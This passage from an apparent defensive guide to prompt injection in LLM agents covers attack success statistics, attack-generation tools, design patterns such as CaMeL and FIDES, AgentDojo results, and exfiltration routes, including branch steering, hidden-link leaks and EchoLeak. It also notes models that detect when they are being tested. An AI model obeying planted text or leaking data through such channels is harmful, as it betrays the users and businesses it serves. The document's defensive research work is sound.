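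The results don't show how likely the next email is to defeat the shop's filter. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests they fed the detector's confidence score back to the attack software, whereas a customer sees at most a reply or a refund. The percentages can't be compared between defences because the benchmarks differed. Nasr and colleagues describe a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, so the figure above 95% doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would work. The models behind the defences date from 2025 or earlier.

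Still, the human results make it hard to attribute all the successful attacks to unrealistic computing budgets. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group broke every one. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously malicious, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would have flagged much more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

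For a team testing its own assistant, the main lesson is that passing a test doesn't show that a defence is secure. The best an evaluation can do, they write, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also found that language models are unreliable judges of whether an attack worked, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The shop can check attacks on refunds more easily, because its payment log records whether a refund went out.

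### When a larger collection of attacks teaches less

If fixed examples are the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on many more generated attacks. He and colleagues tested this in November 2026 and got a surprising result.

The researchers used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a model to write injections by rewarding the ones that work. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They trained separate copies of the agent on each tool's injections, then attacked the copies with three methods not used in the training. Two of these methods could revise their text about 250 times per task. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three hijacked.

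| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying clean behaviour | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying clean behaviour | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. The others are one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The percentages were therefore measured on known weak spots and would probably be lower on a typical mix of tasks.

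He and colleagues think repetition is the likely cause. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can keep earning its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent then encounters thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to the rest.

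To check this, the researchers used a language model to break each injection into its underlying strategies. They then scored how well the strategies collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at around 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. A new tool that gets an extra reward for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the score depends on a language model's judgement and the researchers didn't isolate the effect of repetition.

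Their complete system, PIPETTE, combines the new attack tool with a different training method. Attacks whose text could be repeatedly revised succeeded on 0–10% of the 40 tasks across three models, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more clean tasks than the original. This is a large improvement on the earlier defences, but the developers ran the test themselves, and a 10% success rate would be far too high for an assistant with unrestricted access to refunds.

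A buyer can still use this finding. If a supplier says it trained its model on 100,000 successful injections, the buyer should ask how many different strategies those injections used and whether the test attacks came from the same tool as the training attacks.

### What the 2026 models resist

The leading laboratories now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In these results, resistance depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

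Later models did better on some measures. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, though its overall resistance to attacks on agents was about the same as its predecessors'.

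These figures don't form a single trend. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, yet it scored 2.09% on coding where the older model scored zero. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model, and developers do change their tests. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 partly with a new benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress.

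OpenAI responded by building GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI published the results for two October models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% on resistance to indirect injection. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted, roughly 3% and 4% succeeded. On instruction-hierarchy tests, which check whether a model follows the higher-ranked source, they scored 99.99% and 99.79%. The indirect-injection scores matter more to the shop, because its danger comes from emails and web pages.

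鲍 reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in both training and testing. Those attacks make the test harder than a fixed list would, but attackers who use different methods might do better than GPT-Red. OpenAI also cautions that its models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and sometimes misclassify an obstacle in the test as an injection.

Outside tests can help with this decision. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but the company sells security services and has a reason to advertise that. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) describes a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with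 isolating one variable at a time. Comparisons between system cards lack that control, since the tasks, attackers and number of attempts can all differ.

### What a 1% success rate means

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. The 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from tests with 200 attempts per scenario. The model did extremely well if that is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. But if it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

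The calculation is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. If attempts are similar and one fails, the others probably will too. Sending the same email 100 times to a model that gives nearly the same answer each time is hardly more useful than sending it once. Some tasks may also be easy to hijack and others almost impossible, in which case repeated attempts on the same task will mostly have the same result.

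In the Opus 4.6 results, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and been almost 100% well before the 200th. Assuming independence would therefore have greatly overstated the risk from repeated attempts, though an attacker who kept trying was still more than four times as likely to succeed as one who tried once.

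The error can also go the other way. An attacker who learns from failures may be much more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. He and colleagues separate two abilities that people often call "adaptive": knowing how the defence works, and refining an attack by watching the results. The shop can't count on keeping its defence secret, but it has some control over the feedback. If the assistant issues refunds automatically, a dishonest customer learns within minutes which wording worked. Having staff review refunds slows that learning, and the staff may notice the attempts.

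A result of zero needs similar care. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Those attempts are also weak evidence about a different task, as the contrast between coding and computer use shows.

### Which losses a low rate can protect against

Falling success rates make model-level defences well worth having against small losses that the shop can reverse or absorb. Suppose 30 emails a month contain a copied injection asking for a 60-euro refund. If 10% work, the shop loses an average of 180 euros a month. A better model and a filter that together reduce the rate to 1% would cut that to 18 euros. The web scans by Khodayari and colleagues suggest that much of the injected text in circulation is crude and repetitive, and model-level defences are most likely to stop attacks of that sort.

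The opposing view is that a defence is not a security boundary if any injections get through. Poireault reports that at the Infosecurity Europe 2026 conference, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel urged organisations to go beyond prevention and limit what an agent can do after an injection. Microsoft designs its own products assuming that some injections will succeed. This view is right wherever a single success would be intolerable, for example if it let an attacker steal the customer database. Reducing the success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, but emails cost almost nothing. The extra attempts might help the shop notice the attack, if somebody is watching, but they don't make the theft impossible.

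The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the source. Anyone can send the shop hundreds of emails. Planting text on a supplier's page may require breaking into the site, and the supplier may discover it. A low attack success rate therefore gives more protection on the supplier path, although one planted page could affect many conversations.

In its threat model, the shop could reasonably assume that the model and filter will stop most copied injections, but that a persistent customer will eventually get the support assistant to follow planted text. The shop can then rely on model-level defences to reduce bad drafts and small mistaken refunds, as long as the total loss stays within what it has agreed it can afford. It shouldn't rely on them to keep one customer from seeing another's order, which requires permission checks or an architecture that isolates untrusted text.

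Customers should also be able to get help when a filter flags their email. Someone with a broken kettle may unknowingly forward a long email thread that contains an injection. Sending the flagged email to a member of staff lets the shop deal with the kettle, while silently deleting it leaves the customer without help.

The team can spot an over-optimistic answer before writing any code. One warning sign is a path on the map where a filter is the only protection between a stranger's email and a serious loss. Another is a supplier's success rate given without the task, the number of attempts or whether the attacker could adapt. After launch, a fixed injection test that has recorded no successful attacks for months is weak evidence of security. Rerunning it after a model change can still catch a sudden decline, but it needs new attacks, preferably from people who know how the defence works and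 have permission to try to break it.

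## Choosing an architecture that contains a successful injection

If a persistent customer will eventually get the model to follow planted text, the damage depends on what the model can do then. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a design rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule covers replies as well as tool calls, since a reply can leak data or plant instructions for the next model that reads it. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* warns that a model that reads another model's output, such as a summary of a hostile email, deserves no more trust than the model that wrote it.

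Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They are more hopeful about applications with a narrow job, since designers know in advance which actions it needs. They describe six patterns for such applications.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

The action-selector is the strictest pattern. The model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order or to the password page. Ordinary software carries out the action and never returns the result to the model, so text hidden in an order record has no effect on the model. A hostile request can still make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for whoever is asking. Requests that the developers didn't foresee get no useful answer.

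In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any outside text. Software then makes the calls in order. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an office assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then email John. Someone who has planted text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, because the model fixed the plan before the assistant opened the calendar. But they can rewrite the message, so John might get a false schedule or a request to approve a payment. The pattern also rules out tasks where each step depends on what the previous one found.

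A fixed plan can still be unsafe if it includes tools that an attacker could misuse. For example, if an assistant has committed to searching for files and moving them, planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

Map-reduce is for jobs that involve many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a short answer in a permitted format, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers, using either ordinary code or a model that sees only those answers. If the job is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a hostile file can cause the model reading it to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are read or cause them to be sent elsewhere. The drawback is that any information that doesn't fit the permitted answers is lost. An assistant that sorts product reviews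 under "good price" and "easy to use" will miss the complaint that a kettle smells of plastic.

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023 and returns to it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text, but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, and the privileged model handles only the names. For example, the privileged model can request an email to the address in `$VAR`, and ordinary software fills in the address when the call runs. Planted text therefore can't instruct the privileged model, though it can corrupt the variable's contents. The privileged model also can't adapt its plan to what the text contains.

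Code-then-execute goes further by having the model write a whole program, with loops and conditions. This suits requests such as "tell my regular collaborators I'm on holiday", where the number of emails isn't known in advance. The program can call a quarantined model to interpret outside text. The risk in the calendar example remains, because planted text can still change the body of John's email. The model must also write code in advance for every case the program will have to handle.

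Context-minimisation deals with hostile requests, whereas most of the other patterns rely on the request being benign. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to win a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request from the context window, and the model writes the quote from the query's results alone. The customer's text can't influence the wording of the quote, but it may have influenced the query. The reply also won't reflect anything the customer mentioned that the query left out.

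Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to suit every threat.

### Protecting the plan and protecting its contents

The email to John Doe shows why a team needs to ask for two kinds of protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines both. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values that go into those calls or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs. A fixed plan gives John's assistant control-flow integrity, but untrusted text can still manipulate the message.

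An attack on the contents doesn't need to include an instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer in which the agent follows the user's intended steps exactly but uses an account number supplied by the attacker.

The dual LLM pattern has the same gap, as Willison acknowledges. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may extract the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would send the document there even though its plan hasn't changed.

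Control-flow integrity helps most when the harm would come from an action the injection adds to the plan, and much less when the planned action is already dangerous, such as issuing a refund.

### How CaMeL checks each value

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", tries to provide both kinds of protection. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in four steps:

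1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python without seeing any email, web page or tool result.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where a line needs outside text to be understood, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return the type of value requested, such as an email address.
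3. Every value carries labels, which the designers call capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written in Python. The policy looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line example program. It reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". The text is trusted because the privileged model wrote it into the program, but the address is untrusted because it came from a channel where others can post. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message. In Willison's account, the system could instead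 ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

Somebody has to write and update those policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they stop reading the requests.

Splitting the work between two models can also help protect customers' privacy. Extracting an order number is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the shop's own machines. The company hosting the planning model would then never receive the customers' emails.

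### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Microsoft's FIDES applies the same idea to an agent that plans one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label, which can list everyone who might have written it, and a confidentiality label, which can list everyone who may read it. When the system combines two values x and y, the labels combine too:

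writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the shop's customers Ana and Ben may each read their own order, and staff may read both. Only staff may read a draft that draws on both orders, so a policy can stop the software from sending it to Ana. The software can therefore check one of the shop's harder rules, that the assistant must never show one customer another's address, by tracking which orders a draft used, without having to find addresses in the text. The drawback is that it will also block a draft that used Ben's order but revealed nothing about him.

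FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments depend on trusted data alone. A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A team can relax these policies for a particular tool, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

If the planner read every email directly, its context window would become untrusted at once and the policies would block most of what it tried next. FIDES avoids this by storing less trusted data in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. It can also read the contents itself, but then everything it produces afterwards carries the lower level of trust.

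The quarantined model can answer some questions with just yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. That answer gives the planner at most one bit of information, which a policy may treat as too little to carry an injection. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so four options carry at most two. An attacker can still force the wrong answer, but can't use it to describe a new action.

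### What the tests on AgentDojo found

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a bank, the chat service Slack and a travel agency, and has 97 ordinary user tasks. Testers pair each task with attackers' goals and hide injections in the data that the agent's tools return. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

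Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o. The percentages below are for tasks with no attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
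| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, but it then completed only 42% of tasks, averaged over the four environments, compared with 84% for the agent with no protection. FIDES completed 50% with checks on. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

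Other researchers' tests of CaMeL show the same pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. CaMeL may have lost some tasks because the researchers had to adapt it to their setup. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports a large loss on the banking tasks, which were run three times each. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs on each of two models. Turning the checks off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but let a few attacks through.

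Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of the protection comes from the plan alone. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker cannot steal money if the user has only asked for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so security depended on checking the values.

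*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds AgentDojo for teams of cooperating agents and compares CaMeL with undefended agents on newer models. It runs CaMeL without policies, so the results mostly reflect control-flow integrity.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, each agent running CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
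| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a protective architecture, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo therefore no longer distinguishes a sound architecture from an ordinary agent on a strong model. The better argument for CaMeL is that its planner never reads the attacker's text, however clever that text is. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much useful work an architecture prevents.

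### Recovering the lost work

Some of the loss comes from planners that write poor programs, and this part shrinks as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to describe exactly what each tool returns, because CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure. A team would need to write this description once for each tool.

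Better models can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and pay a bill as the file instructs, so untrusted text has to determine where the money goes. Costa and colleagues regard many such failures as intended. Garby and colleagues instead let the planner "endorse" an untrusted value by stating explicitly in the program that it accepts the value for a particular purpose. Their agent matched the utility of CaMeL running without policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

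In both successful attacks, the agent was supposed to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The system can't use labels to distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one when both arrive by the same route. Without endorsement, it blocks the attack but can't pay the genuine invoice either. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they were trying to stop. For a shop, the practical answer may be to keep account numbers in a list that staff maintain, so that an invoice can identify the supplier but can't change where the money goes.

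Other tasks fail because the plan doesn't cover what happens. This is a severe problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a pop-up can appear at any time. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write fallback branches for such events. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) combines several plans into one. Of 55 tasks that a standard plan completed only on the second to fifth attempt, the combined plan completed 27 on the first.

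FIDES plans step by step, so less of the task has to be worked out in advance, but this can use many more tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the version based on CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

CaMeL also detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, and by then the program may have taken several actions that are hard to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software maps every path the program could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule, such as sending money to a recipient whose details came from an untrusted source. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe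 program.

### Attacks that leave the plan intact

Foerster and colleagues call one such attack branch steering. Many plans for browsing the web include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the model reading the screen returned the fake notice's position. The agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site, although every action was part of the original plan. The researchers tried checking the model's answer against the page's code and against a second model, but some versions of the attack got past these defences.

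The plan itself can also give an attacker control. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policy checks and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop that translated the file's contents into tool calls, with a branch for each tool. An attacker who could write to the file could then choose which tools to call. Control-flow integrity offered no protection because the program ran exactly as planned.

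Another weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent all ran CaMeL without policies. They asked the team to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator never obeyed the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. They fixed this by giving each request separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded after that, but the average completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points. The shop would need the same separation if it split its assistant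 into a refund agent and a reply agent.

The labels can be wrong too. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program runs the line that changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip that line, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. They wrote an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak. A team is unlikely to write its own proofs, but it can reasonably ask the supplier of an information-flow system what its labels fail to track.

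### An architecture for the support assistant

CaMeL and FIDES both start with a request from a trusted user, but the shop's assistant usually starts with an email from a stranger. If a privileged model wrote a program from that email, the untrusted customer would control the assistant's plan.

The shop's developers should therefore write the programs for customer email in advance and use a quarantined model only to choose among them. But a privileged model can safely turn a request from staff into a program, for example when someone on the support team asks for a comparison between a supplier's page and the open orders.

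| Function | Pattern | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sort email into refunds, deliveries, product questions and other | Action-selector | Send an email down the wrong route |
| Answer a question about shop policy | Context-minimisation, with the model choosing a help page and the software then removing the email | Bring up the wrong help page |
| Start a refund | Code-then-execute, with a program written by the developers | Make a false claim about the customer's own order |
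| Draft any other reply | Dual LLM, with the recipient fixed in code | Put false statements in the draft |
| Check supplier pages for recalls | Map-reduce, with one yes-or-no answer for each page and product | Hide or invent a recall of that supplier's products |
| Carry out a one-off request from staff | CaMeL | Change the contents of a summary, but not who receives it |

The refund function shows how the labels work. In the shop's first design, the model could open any customer's order. NCC Group advises developers to keep details such as a user's ID out of the model's hands and have ordinary software supply them. Here the assistant replies to a refund email with a link. The customer signs in and picks the order, and the following program runs:

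```
order = order_picked_after_sign_in()   # source: shop       readers: customer, staff
email = original_email()               # source: customer   readers: customer, staff

reason = quarantined_model(            # source: customer   readers: customer, staff
    "Why does the customer want a refund?",
    email,
    choices=["damaged", "missing", "unwanted", "other"])

if reason in ["damaged", "missing"]:
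    request_refund(
        order=order.id,                # source: shop
        amount=order.amount_paid,      # source: shop
        card=order.payment_card)       # source: shop
else:
    send_to_staff(email)
```

The policy on `request_refund` requires the order number, the amount and the card to come from the shop's own records. A strict policy would also prevent the customer's email from influencing the decision to call `request_refund`. The developers make an exception because the email can influence that decision only by selecting one of four reasons.

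Suppose the email contains planted text demanding 900 euros on a new card. At most, that text can make the quarantined model answer "damaged" when the customer just doesn't want the kettle. The payment system then receives a request to refund the customer's 60 euro payment to the original card. A dishonest customer could get the same result by lying. Refund limits or human approval can deal with both cases.

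Anyone can see where the amount comes from in such a short program, but the labels become useful when somebody changes it. If a developer later adds partial refunds and lets the quarantined model read the amount from the email, the amount will carry the label "customer" and the policy will block the call. The team then has to decide openly what limit to set on amounts taken from customers' emails.

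The drawbacks of this design are that customers who have forgotten their password need another way to get a refund, and that staff will probably have to handle an email about two broken items from different orders. Drafts remain the weakest part because nothing in the architecture checks whether a supplier's claim is true.

### How to choose

The choice depends mostly on how predictable the task is and whether untrusted text has to decide the next step. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks in a similar way. By their count, 26 need a fixed series of calls and no model to interpret outside text. Another 51 need a model to interpret outside text, but the text doesn't affect which calls come next. In the remaining 20, the text does affect which calls come next. Most of those 20 are banking and Slack tasks, so a team can't assume that its own application will have the same mix.

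When developers can list the steps in advance, an action-selector or a program they write themselves is safest and easiest to test. When the steps vary but a trusted person makes the request, a planner such as CaMeL's can write the program each time. Map-reduce fits when the same question applies to many documents and a short answer is enough.

If the next step must depend on untrusted text, the team should try to limit it to a short list of options, as in the refund program. Every option has to be acceptable even if an attacker picks it. Some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", can't be limited this way. None of the six patterns makes such a task safe for a model with powerful tools, so either the model that reads the email should have no consequential tools or a person should make the decision.

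The design itself can show signs of a poor choice. One is a privileged model that reads free text written by the quarantined model, since this exposes it to the untrusted content the pattern was meant to keep away from it. Another is a program with a branch for every tool. A long list of exceptions to the policies is also a sign, because it suggests that the task depends on untrusted text more than the team has admitted.

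Before writing any code, the shop can test its choice by working through 100 past emails by hand, using only the steps its programs would allow. The emails that can't be completed this way show how much extra staff time the architecture would require. If half of the 100 need a step that no program contains, the team has misjudged how predictable the work is.

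## Limiting permissions, outbound channels and stored memory

Even with the architecture above, planted text can trigger a refund nobody is owed or put a false statement in a draft. How much harm follows depends on limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. For every tool call, the team needs to know whose credentials it uses and the most harmful call those credentials allow. The team also needs to know how data can leave the system, what persists after the session, and who would notice an attack.

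### Credentials and the worst possible call

A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to another program that a request is authorized. If the shop's assistant runs on one account with full access, every tool call has that access, no matter whose email led to it.

With per-user credentials, each call has only the permissions of the user it serves. When Ana signs in, the shop's software issues a token in her name, and the order system checks that token before it returns anything. If the model requests Ben's order during Ana's session, the order system rejects the call. The token stays in the code around the model and is never passed to the model itself, so planted text can't get the model to print it.

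This doesn't help much when the user is a staff member who can open every order. A per-task credential is narrower because it specifies the action, the records and an expiry time. Suppose someone on the support team asks the application to compare a supplier's page with the open orders. The software could issue a token that permits reading open orders for that supplier's products, expires after ten minutes and doesn't permit sending email. The summary appears on the staff member's screen, and instructions planted on the supplier's page can't cause it to be sent elsewhere.

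The team can apply the same thinking to the tools themselves, by writing down the worst call each one allows.

| General tool | Worst call | Narrow replacement | Worst call that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run any database query | Copy the whole customer table | Look up delivery status for the signed-in customer's order | Read that customer's delivery status |
| Send email to any address | Send order records to an outsider | Reply to the signed-in customer | Send that customer a misleading reply |
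| Open any web address | Put private data in the address | Read a supplier page from a fixed list | Read a false page |
| Refund any amount to any card | Empty the shop's account | Refund the recorded payment to the original card | Refund an order that doesn't qualify |

Narrow tools take longer to write, and the shop will need more of them. But if the developers can't describe in one sentence the most harmful call a tool allows, the tool is probably too general.

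Some tools have to be general, such as one that runs code or opens attachments. These belong in a sandbox, an environment that the operating system isolates from everything else. To read a customer's PDF receipt, the software could start a new sandbox containing only that file, with no credentials, no network access and a 30-second time limit, then delete the sandbox after extracting the text. A malicious PDF could still return false text, but it couldn't steal other data or credentials.

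Ordinary code should also enforce spending limits. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists endless loops and floods of expensive tool calls among the threats to a running application. A cap of ten tool calls per email would stop both, and few genuine support questions should need more.

### Routes by which data can leave

Microsoft describes four routes for leaking data that researchers have demonstrated. The model's answer can leak data through an image that loads automatically, as in the earlier example of a draft reply, or through a link that someone clicks. A tool can publish the data directly. The fourth route is a covert channel, in which the attacker learns something by seeing whether a tool call happened.

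A covert channel that carries only one bit per call can still leak more data over many calls. A six-digit order number has a million possible values, so 20 yes-or-no signals are enough to convey it (2^20 is slightly more than a million). Someone who controls a supplier's website could read such signals from its visitor log if the assistant fetched pages in response to emails. The shop can close this channel by fetching every supplier page once a night, whatever the day's emails contain.

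The usual control for the other tool calls is an allow-list of the network destinations the application may contact. A firewall or proxy outside the application should enforce the list, so that a hijacked tool can't switch it off. The model should pick a destination from the list and never write the address itself, since even a domain name can carry data. Every listed destination also needs checking for features that forward requests to other sites.

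The shop's software can control images and links when it renders the model's output, or turns it into what a person sees. Showing plain text is safest. If the shop wants formatting, the software can permit a few harmless kinds, such as bold text and lists, and discard everything else. Removing known bad patterns is weaker because the developers have to think of every way to write a link.

Blocking images alone isn't enough. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024 in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July. The paper also covers a similar weakness in Amazon Q, Amazon's business assistant, for which the remedy is to stop displaying links. The shop can't remove every link, since customers want to track their parcels, but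 its software can take the tracking link from the order record and add it after the model has finished writing.

### EchoLeak as a chain of design decisions

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how several of these weaknesses combine. An outsider sent an employee an email containing planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved the email along with private material, and its answer sent some of that material to the outsider's server. This is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything.

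*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step, drawing on the account of Aim Security, which found it. Each step depended on a design decision.

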